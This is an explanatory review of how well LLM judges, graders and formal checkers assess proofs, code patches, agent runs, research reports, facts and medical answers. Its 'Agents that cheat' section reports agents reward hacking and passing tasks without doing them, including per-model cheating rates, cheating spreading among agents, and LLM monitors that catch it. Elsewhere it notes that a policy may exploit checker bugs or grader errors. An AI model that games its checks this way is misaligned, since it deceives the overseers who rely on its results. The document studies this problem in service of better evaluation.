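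Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro stricter criteria, which penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The stricter criteria had little effect on its scores, and their correlation with the experts' scores fell from 0.69 to 0.67. A slight drop is unsurprising because the experts had graded by the original criteria.

### Ranking models is easier than grading a proof

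A judge can rank models well while grading single proofs badly. Luong and colleagues, whose team developed Google's IMO systems, built a judge called ProofAutoGrader from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It takes the problem, a reference solution and grading guidelines as input, and gives a grade on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7. They compared it with human experts on 840 solutions, from 14 models on 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. The judge's average grades for the models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Over 170 internal systems, the correlation was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

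To test judges on single proofs, the team built IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions with human grades. The judge sees only the problem and the solution, and must grade the solution as correct, almost correct, partially correct or incorrect. The four categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%.

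Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. ProofAutoGrader has a reference solution and guidelines, and averaging over 30 problems removes much of the noise. If a judge's grades were typically off by two points at random, the average of 30 grades would typically be off by 2/√30, or about 0.4 points.

Even when grades are averaged, a high correlation does not show that a judge grades accurately. A judge that gave every solution one point too many would still correlate perfectly with the experts. The 14 models' expert scores on the advanced problems also ranged widely, from 3% to 66%, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The 170 internal systems were probably more alike, which may be why the correlation was lower for them. Average grades are enough to compare models that differ widely in ability, but training and best-of-N sampling depend on verdicts about individual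 proofs.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) shows how newer models grade single proofs. The team took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the score by a particular number of points, such as an unjustified use of a lemma. This produced 48 flawed solutions, and two experts graded each one from 0 to 7.

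The study measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, in which a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Every model tested scored below 0.70 when given a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

Most errors were on the generous side. With the reference and marking scheme available, Gemini 3 Pro's most common grade out of 16 attempts was 1.4 points too high on average, and Kimi K2.5's was 2.2 points too high. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of four models examined in detail, was slightly strict. Its agreement with the experts was 0.64, compared with 0.45 for Gemini.

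The study has only 48 solutions to six problems, and people designed the errors. Malik and colleagues found that reward models detect deliberate mistakes more easily than natural ones, so judges might do worse on errors that a strong policy makes on its own.

A judge whose grades often differ from human grades may still be able to tell complete proofs from incomplete ones. In *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 385 solutions by various models to 2025 olympiad problems without a reference. Only 32% of its grades were within one point of the human grade, while giving every solution the most common grade would have achieved 56%. Most of the disagreement was over weak and partial solutions, which it overrated, but it separated solutions worth five points or more from the rest fairly well.

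Partial credit is harder to assign because the judge must assess how far an unfinished argument has got. A judge that can solve the problem one way may still be unable to complete the approach it is grading. A clear verdict on complete proofs may be enough for filtering, but in training on problems that the policy rarely solves, inflated partial credit would reward unfinished arguments that only look promising.

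### What a formal proof checker guarantees

A formal proof avoids these problems because it leaves no steps to the reader. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a language such as Lean. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps and a few axioms. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. The check requires no understanding of the idea behind the proof, and a convincing style cannot influence it.

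The AI proofs of autumn 2026 show how long formal proofs can get. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a release with no conventional paper, only a four-page note and Lean source code. The code had about 17 million lines, so someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish.

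The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

- The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in number theory and Lean had examined it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
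- The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

The last check guards against a flaw in the checker itself. In August 2026, Lean's chief developer published an account of a soundness bug in the kernel. A strong policy that trains against a checker might find such a bug before people do. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers also worked on an exported file that could not run code, so hidden instructions in the source could not have interfered.

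*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists further safeguards. The main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so the code does not assume what it should prove. The 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, which rules out a hidden change to a definition. One independent checker checked the full export in under 28 minutes.

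Mathematicians knew that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true well before they had a readable explanation of the proof, and no learned judge or human referee had to follow the argument first. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the main checks and began a guide to the proof for human readers. The November 22 version is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright.

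### What the checker leaves to judgement

A checker cannot verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, and 1/0 equals 0. These conventions are harmless to people who know them, but a careless translation can turn a hard theorem into an easier one with a valid proof. Someone therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy, because the statement is short and experts had examined it before the proof existed.

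OpenAI's release of October 2026 was harder to assess. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none with Lean code, over a sign error. This is weak evidence that formal checking prevents such errors, because all three would lack code about one time in six even if errors were unrelated to whether a manuscript had code.

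A paper can come with Lean code and still have no formal proof of its main result. Xena, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, counts 290 theorems with code and estimates that for about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is an intermediate result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could still think the main result had been formally proved. Xena notes that nobody had yet tested the release systematically.

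The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the claim that a smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere must also have the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, called exotic spheres, but that result depends on the written arguments.

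Comparing a formal statement with its intended meaning is usually much less work than checking a proof, and the work does not grow with the length of the proof. It can still be difficult when a theorem needs many new definitions, and an AI system may write those definitions too. A mistake in a shared definition would affect every theorem built on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

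The 55% of OpenAI's manuscripts without code have no formal check, so readers must judge the written proofs. These are research results, harder than the olympiad and university problems researchers have used to test learned judges. They also have no reference solutions if the problems were previously open.

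## Code, agents and research reports

A computer can test a program by running it, but passing a test guarantees much less than passing a formal proof checker, because a test covers only the inputs and behaviour its author thought of. A person or a learned judge has to assess the rest, and larger work leaves more to assess.

A judge needs little more than the specification and the code to assess a single function, and it has both. But a change to a repository, the full set of files behind a piece of software, can break code that the judge never sees. An agent, a model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a browser or a command line, also changes files and databases as it works. The judge usually has only a log of the calls and responses, so it may have to work out from step 3 whether the file that the agent needs at step 40 still exists. In a research report, a sentence can be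 clear and plausible but misstate its source, and the judge can find the error only by checking the source.

### Feedback on short programs

Even short programs can be hard to judge. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* (Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues) gives further results from the Singapore study behind *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Most of the judges accepted nearly all the valid feedback but missed most of the invalid feedback. To catch invalid feedback, a judge has to find the real bug in the program and notice that the feedback describes something else.

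Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). With 7.5% of the feedback invalid, Gemini would reject 40 of the 75 invalid pieces in every 1,000 and 150 of the 925 valid ones. Nearly four fifths of its rejections would therefore be wrong.

A majority vote cut the largest error in estimating a model's success rate only from 17.6 percentage points to 14.8, because most of the judges were too lenient. Counting feedback as invalid whenever at least four of the 14 judges rejected it cut the error to 2.8 points. A statistical correction that used human labels for five models' feedback cut it to 1.2 points. The labels took about 200 hours to produce. Missed mistakes and false alarms can cancel out in an overall rate, so a low error doesn't show that the four-vote rule rejected the right pieces of feedback.

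Judges of code are sometimes too strict. Shu's panel of 2026 models leaned towards rejecting correct programs, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports systematic "overcorrection" by models that decide, without running tests, whether code meets its requirements. The paper links such biases to prompts that ask for explanations and fixes. Asking for a fix suggests that something is wrong, which may push the judge towards finding a fault. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier work that verdicts on code depend on the model, the task format and the prompt. Error rates measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

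### Judging code without running it

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs based on programming contest problems. Each pair contained two programs, two repairs to a faulty program, or two test cases (each an input and its expected output), one correct and one wrong. The labels came from existing tests and known outputs, but the judges could not run any code.

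Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, choosing correctly in 82% of pairs on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 59%, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that does, scored 66%. Models fine-tuned as judges often did worse than general reasoning models. AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model trained on pairs of programs written by GPT-4o, scored 55%, barely above guessing. This fits the earlier evidence that judges trained on older models' outputs struggle with those of newer models, but the low score may also reflect a reward model's inability to reason through the code.

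The benchmark includes programs written by models of different strength. The table shows how five judges performed on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the best-of-five columns, a judge gets credit for a correct program only if it prefers that program to every wrong one for the same problem.

| Judge | Pairs, Claude 3.7 | Pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best of five, Claude 3.7 | Best of five, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
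|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 73% | 82% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 69% | 73% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | 88% | 61% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 60% | 61% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 61% | 46% | 30% |

All 17 judges in the best-of-five test did worse on Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs, but the two sets contain different problems. Each policy's set includes only problems for which that policy wrote both correct and wrong programs, and the problems Gemini sometimes failed were probably harder. Zhou and colleagues found a similar decline with the problems held fixed, so both the problems and the policy may contribute here. For a developer who uses best-of-N sampling, the cause matters less than the decline itself, because a judge can only help on problems where the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

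Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct program in 99% of easy pairs and 62% of hard ones, and many judges scored below 50% on the hard pairs. Jiang and colleagues defined a hard pair as one that few of the strongest judges got right, which partly accounts for the low scores on those pairs.

Grading programs one at a time made the task even harder. When QwQ-32B scored each program from 1 to 5, it gave the correct program the higher score in 46% of pairs, the wrong program the higher score in 7%, and both programs the same score in the remaining 47%. The tied scores would give a policy in training no reward signal favoring the correct program.

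### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench is a widely used test of whether agents can fix real problems in open-source software. In each task, the agent receives a description of a problem and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs the tests that developers wrote for their own fix.

Those tests can miss a great deal. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch to Django, a web framework, that changed how Django escapes text (replaces characters that have a special role in HTML). The patch passed because the tests checked only the escaped text and never ran the code that later handles URLs. A judge who read only the patch would have missed that code too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) points out that a test may also run the right code but check only its superficial behaviour. Its remedy is to write plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then add tests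 that reject them.

Estimates of the problem's size vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches written by an agent built on GPT-4, in which 12.75% of the patches were wrong but passed. It also cites a study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

Far more patches fail when the standard is whether a project's maintainers would accept them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI patches from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

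That figure allows for inconsistency among the maintainers. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. On this scale, the models' maintainer scores were about 24 percentage points below their test scores.

Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour cannot detect. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. A larger share of patches passed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found functional faults in a larger number of the passing patches. With later Claude models, more of the remaining objections concerned code quality. The gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate seemed to widen by about 10 percentage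 points a year, but this trend largely disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. Each model had one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would get. No LLM judge reviewed the same patches, so the study cannot show whether an LLM judge would have caught what the tests missed.

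Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers write tests for one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. This seems to be the smaller problem in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version that METR used. When the maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one.

A learned judge that is given a known solution can be strict in the same way. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge on merge conflicts, which arise when two people edit the same part of a file in incompatible ways. The judge compared each proposed resolution with the developer's own. On 292 human-labelled cases, it accepted none of the bad resolutions and only 64.6% of the good ones. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether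 reported security flaws matched known ones and agreed with two human experts on 48 of 50 reports. It rejected the other two, which the experts had accepted as matches.

A judge with even more information can look beyond the result. *BuggyMLE* (2026) plants bugs in machine-learning code and asks agents to repair it. The reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8, sees the original, broken and repaired code, along with a list of which bugs lowered the program's score. It can therefore reject a repair that restores the score but leaves the real bug in place. The list exists only because the researchers planted the bugs.

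### Judging an agent's next step

*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether multimodal models, which can read images as well as text, recognise a good step in an agent's work. Each of the 1,136 items gives the judge a situation and two responses, one better than the other. The situations include using a website, driving a car and planning a trip.

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average score, 61.6%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 61.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini scored 73% on perception, such as locating an item on a screen, and 70% on planning, but only 38% on safety, which was the main reason its average was low.

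In one safety test, pop-ups are designed to lure the agent into an unsafe action. As judges, Gemini chose the safe response 23.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15%. Both scores are far below the 50% expected from random choice, so the judges systematically preferred the unsafe response. The pop-ups may have misled the judges too. When selecting pairs, Men and colleagues favoured those that were difficult for three small models, which probably lowered the scores somewhat. The judges date from 2024, and newer models may well be misled less often.

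### Agents that cheat

An agent can also get a passing result without doing the task properly, and a judge that looks only at the result may not notice. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat this way. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. The table also includes figures for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

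| Agent | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The same judge would have very different problems with these agents. Suppose it catches 80% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. In 1,000 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash, it would catch about 502 of the 628 cheating runs, miss the other 126 and raise about seven false alarms. In 1,000 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, it would catch about six of the eight cheating runs and raise about 20 false alarms. It would fall behind on agreement here, because accepting every run would be right more often, 99.2% of the time. To avoid this, it would need a false alarm rate below about 0.65%.

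*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a 2026 study, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder variants. It also found that in 72% of cheating episodes, the agent's reasoning included an explicit rationale. A judge that reads the reasoning therefore often has direct evidence of cheating, although the rationale may present the shortcut as a legitimate solution.

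Learned judges have done fairly well at spotting cheating in programming tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared an LLM judge with extra tests hidden from the agent, and checked both against human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests improved detection very little. Spotting cheating differs from deciding whether a program is correct, because signs of cheating may be visible in the agent's actions even when the program's faults are not.

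Ambiguous cases and long runs are harder to judge. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an LLM monitor that reads an agent's whole run, including its reasoning, and labels individual actions. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had already found. It still treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds. The test may overstate how much cheating the monitor catches, since it cannot include cheating that people overlooked.

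Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading among agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents across six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. In another experiment, 34% cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. The reviewer's verdict was right, but the rejected work still served as an example. A developer would have to reject such work and also hide it from other agents.

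### Planting faults in research reports

Research agents search for sources, read them and write a report with citations. Their work is especially hard to label, because two good reports on the same question can use different sources and reach different conclusions. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known fault to existing work and testing whether judges prefer the original.

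The researchers began with runs by capable research agents. A run consists of a question, a series of steps and a final report, and each step contains reasoning, a tool call and the tool's response. The researchers chose a type of fault and where to put it, and checked that the original did not already have that fault there. A language model then rewrote only that step or passage, keeping it fluent.

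Automatic filters removed pairs with no real change or with formatting that gave the fault away. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise then checked that each edited version contained the intended fault, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.86. The benchmark, REFLECT, contains 140 faults in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in final reports.

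In the main test, each judge scored the original and the edited version separately. It got credit only if it scored the original higher, so ties counted as misses.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
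| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The best scores were 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on reports. Guessing is the wrong baseline for these scores, because a judge that noticed no faults would tend to score both versions the same and get close to 0%. It would get about 50% only if it gave random scores on a fine scale. GPT-5.3-Codex had the best tool-use score, but it still scored the faulty version at least as highly as the original in 45.5% of pairs.

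The judges may have detected the faults despite their low accuracy. A judge might detect one bad step in a long run and still score the run 4 out of 5. That could be a reasonable overall grade, but if the sound run also scored 4, training would reward both equally. Using such small edits therefore makes the test demanding in a way that matters for training, but matters less to a developer who only wants to tell good agents from bad ones.

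Judges did much better when they graded individual steps or passages instead of the whole. On reasoning faults, GPT-5.4's score rose from 37% to 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. On reports, GPT-5.4's score rose from 38% to 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 33% to 57%. Some faults, including shallow reflection and drifting off topic, became harder to find this way, because a step can look fine by itself and still do little for the task.

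Checking every step also creates more chances for false alarms. If a judge wrongly objected to 2% of sound steps, it would object at least once in 64% of flawless 50-step runs. The accuracy figures in REFLECT measure only whether the original scores higher than the faulty version, so they leave out false alarms.

Wang and colleagues also had judges pick the original from a group that included four to seven faulty versions. Judges were less accurate than on single pairs, and their accuracy fell most for faults within the agent's run. Best-of-N sampling with an agent also requires choosing among several candidates, although real candidates would usually differ by more than one edited step.

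Judges were especially likely to miss cases where the evidence did not support what an agent wrote. GPT-5.4 detected 10 of the 11 structural faults in tool use, but only 55% of faults in faithfulness (whether the agent stayed true to its evidence) and 37% of faults in groundedness (whether it had evidence for what it wrote). Even the best judge of groundedness, Claude Opus 4.7, detected only 52% of those faults.

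In final reports, GPT-5.4 detected 34% of faithfulness faults, such as unsupported claims, and 48% of synthesis faults, which concern how the report brings its material together. No judge detected more than 43% of relevance faults. Unsupported claims are a particular problem for a judge that reads quickly for overall quality, because they can be as fluent as true ones, whereas a structural fault may be visible in the tool call itself. To find an unsupported claim, the judge has to locate the right passage in the agent's sources and compare the two, which it cannot do if it has only the report.

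## Factual claims, professional work and writing

A judge checking a research report for unsupported claims can open the report's sources. But many factual claims come without sources, and for those the judge has only what it learned in training. In professional work, experts often disagree about what a good answer is, and in fiction the only standard is what readers prefer.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when someone can pick a name from a list but cannot remember it unaided. A computational gap exists because some solutions, such as a completed Sudoku, take far less work to check than to find. An aesthetic gap is the difference between appreciating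 good work and producing it, as most people who can see that Shakespeare wrote well cannot write like him.

### Recognition comes before recall

Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 150 invented facts, each worded in ten different ways. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. After each training pass, the researchers asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one, using questions that never appeared in training.

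All eight models learned to check the facts before they could produce them. For a while, some could verify facts with accuracy well above chance but could almost never state them. More training usually closed this gap, though it persisted throughout training in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, which developers normally watch, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A model can therefore remain a usable judge of facts it can no longer state.

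In the last experiment, the researchers changed the answer in every training sentence. The models switched from the old answer to the new one, but when asked to check the two answers, they confirmed both. None of the new sentences stated that the old answer was now wrong. Real updates often work the same way, since publishing a new medical guideline does not correct every page that repeats the old one. A judge that confirms both answers would accept an outdated answer from a policy.

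### Index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers

To see whether large models behave similarly, Davidson and colleagues tested the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on real facts from 2002 to 2024. They used closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which the press covers heavily; scores of NBA basketball games, which get less coverage; and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, which few people mention after the draw. They created false versions by moving the index by up to 2%, changing a score by one to ten points, or altering two of the five main lottery numbers.

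When a fact had little coverage, the models could neither produce nor check it. With more coverage they could check it but not produce it, and with the most coverage they could do both. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

These rates show how good a policy each model could keep up with as a judge. A judge with true positive rate p and true negative rate q falls behind on agreement once the policy's success rate exceeds

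q / (q + 1 − p)

The table applies this formula to the averages over the three kinds of fact, with reasoning effort set to low.

| Model | Facts produced | True values accepted | False values rejected | Falls behind a policy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 78% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 82% |
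| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 72% |

GPT 5.4 mini could produce only 30% of the facts, but as a judge it could roughly keep up with a policy as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced 65%. Part of the judge's advantage comes from the format, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never when the task is to give the result of a lottery draw.

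The thresholds are probably too generous, since the false values were random changes and a policy's own mistakes are likely to be more plausible. Another test used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. Models had more trouble rejecting a song that had held the same position in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten. For the song from a nearby week, the odds of a correct rejection were about 42% lower for GPT 5.4 and 37% lower for Gemini 3 Flash.

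The two models also accepted the same false statements 3.3 times as often as chance would predict for index values, and 2.3 times as often for basketball scores. Some of this overlap may be because older facts are harder for every model, but the overlap would still make one model a weaker judge of the other.

Judges may also guess when they should abstain. Several models declined to state lottery numbers, but none declined to judge whether given numbers were correct. Asked about one old draw, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that statements in such prompts usually match the record. In another case, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably made up to test it. More reasoning effort did not help GPT 5.4 mini recall facts. It raised the share of true values the model accepted from 71% to 91%, but lowered the share of false values it rejected from 54% to 43%.

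A factual judge should therefore have its largest lead on facts with moderate coverage, which it can recognise but a policy often cannot recall. On famous facts, the policy is nearly always right, so even a few false alarms can put the judge behind. On obscure facts, the judge is guessing. As a policy improves, a larger share of its remaining errors is likely to concern obscure or recently changed facts, so a weaker judge should catch a smaller share of them. Davidson and colleagues did not test this directly, because they did not have the models judge one another's answers.

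### How disagreement between people limits a judge

An index value can be checked against a public record, but for most professional work the labels come from experts. Low agreement between a judge and an expert can mean that the judge is weak, that experts hold different standards, or that the labels are noisy because the same expert might decide differently on another day.

As on MT-Bench, disagreement between people also limits how high any judge can score. If experts must choose one of two outputs, and two experts agree with probability h, the best possible judge agrees with a single expert at a rate c in the range

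h ≤ c ≤ (1 + √(2h − 1)) / 2

The lower limit assumes a mix of obvious comparisons and even splits, and the upper limit assumes that every comparison is equally clear.

In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI tested models on tasks from a range of occupations. Experts compared work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced it, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. The formula puts the best possible score between 71% and 82%, so the grader could be as much as 16 points below what a judge could achieve, though it is only five points below the rate at which experts agree with each other.

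### Medicine

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests models on health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for a good reply, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, and a grader decides whether the reply meets each one. Graders are usually scored by macro F1, which, like balanced accuracy, weights the verdicts "met" and "not met" equally. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 as the grader, while physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the topic.

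Borgohain and Mariathas examined 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians to find out why the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Disagreement was about as common where the medicine was uncertain (13.4%) as where nothing was uncertain (13.2%), but it was 28.0% where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. Contested medical standards therefore do not seem to be a main cause of disagreement.

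However, these tags explain only about 3% of the variation. Differences in individual physicians' strictness also explain little, and most of the variation is specific to the case. No physician graded the same case twice, so this variation could be either differences of opinion or noise. Noise can be large in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined the same borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

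The written standard also has fairly solid support. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the criteria in HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines. This successor to HealthBench is based on clinicians' own chats. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in a guideline, 28 contradicted one, and nine concerned points where the guideline noted a lack of consensus or evidence. A language model did most of the matching, but the researchers checked its work and estimated an error rate of at most 3%.

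Grading criteria that are sound in one country can be wrong in another. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan and compared the result with a plain translation. In one conversation, a user from Brazil has chest pain, and the translated criteria still required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 replies by 18 models met that criterion, but 48 met it when the Japanese number was substituted, so a grader that applied the translated criteria perfectly would have penalised good advice. One reply by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 under the translated criteria and 0.84 under the adapted ones.

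More than a third of the problems the team corrected during quality control came from the original benchmark. One criterion deducted eight points for desirable first aid. Another set of criteria both awarded seven points and deducted ten for stopping the same medication.

Hisada and colleagues also compared nine grader configurations with physicians on 997 verdicts. Against the final labels, which a physician-led review had settled, the graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851, and the two sets of physicians' verdicts scored 0.858 and 0.898. Two physicians compared with each other scored only 0.756, but this does not show that the graders were better than physicians, because the graders' scores measure agreement with the final labels.

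That second comparison favours the physicians because the labels came from their own verdicts, so where two physicians disagreed, one of them had to be right. A fairer comparison would be with a physician who had no part in the labels. If physicians make independent errors at the same rate, the formula for the upper limit implies that this physician would be correct about 86% of the time. The best grader would then be roughly as reliable as one physician.

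That grader was Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off, an open model that the team could run locally. GPT-6.1-Sol, a much stronger model, came last. Deciding whether a reply meets a clear criterion apparently takes less skill than giving good medical advice, which is encouraging for weaker judges. The people who write the criteria now do the harder part, and a grader that follows their criteria will miss errors they did not anticipate.

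More structured criteria can also improve agreement. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of AI health assistants, graders given general principles reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.43 with a panel of six experts. A structured rubric raised this to 0.79, with the largest improvements in judging action plans, explanations and the use of health data. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the instructions rather than from a dispute over the standard.

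### Law and office work

There is less evidence on legal work. *SteuerLLM* (2026) compared an LLM's grades with those of three people on answers about German tax law. Only 20 of the statements have grades from all three people, which is too few to measure precisely how often they disagree, let alone how close a judge comes to the limit their disagreement sets.

Studies of office work are larger, and their results depend heavily on how precise the question is. In *MKA* (2026), three people and an automated grader judged whether work on 50 professional tasks met specific criteria. The people were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria. Pairs of people agreed 99.8% of the time, and the grader agreed with a person 96.2% of the time.

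*MKA* describes the grader's agreement with people as 96.4% of the human level, but the gap is much larger when measured by error rates. The grader disagreed with people 3.8% of the time, about 19 times as often as people disagreed with each other (0.2%). A contested standard and noisy labels can explain only a small part of the grader's 3.8%. The rest is its own mistakes, which a policy could learn to exploit during training.

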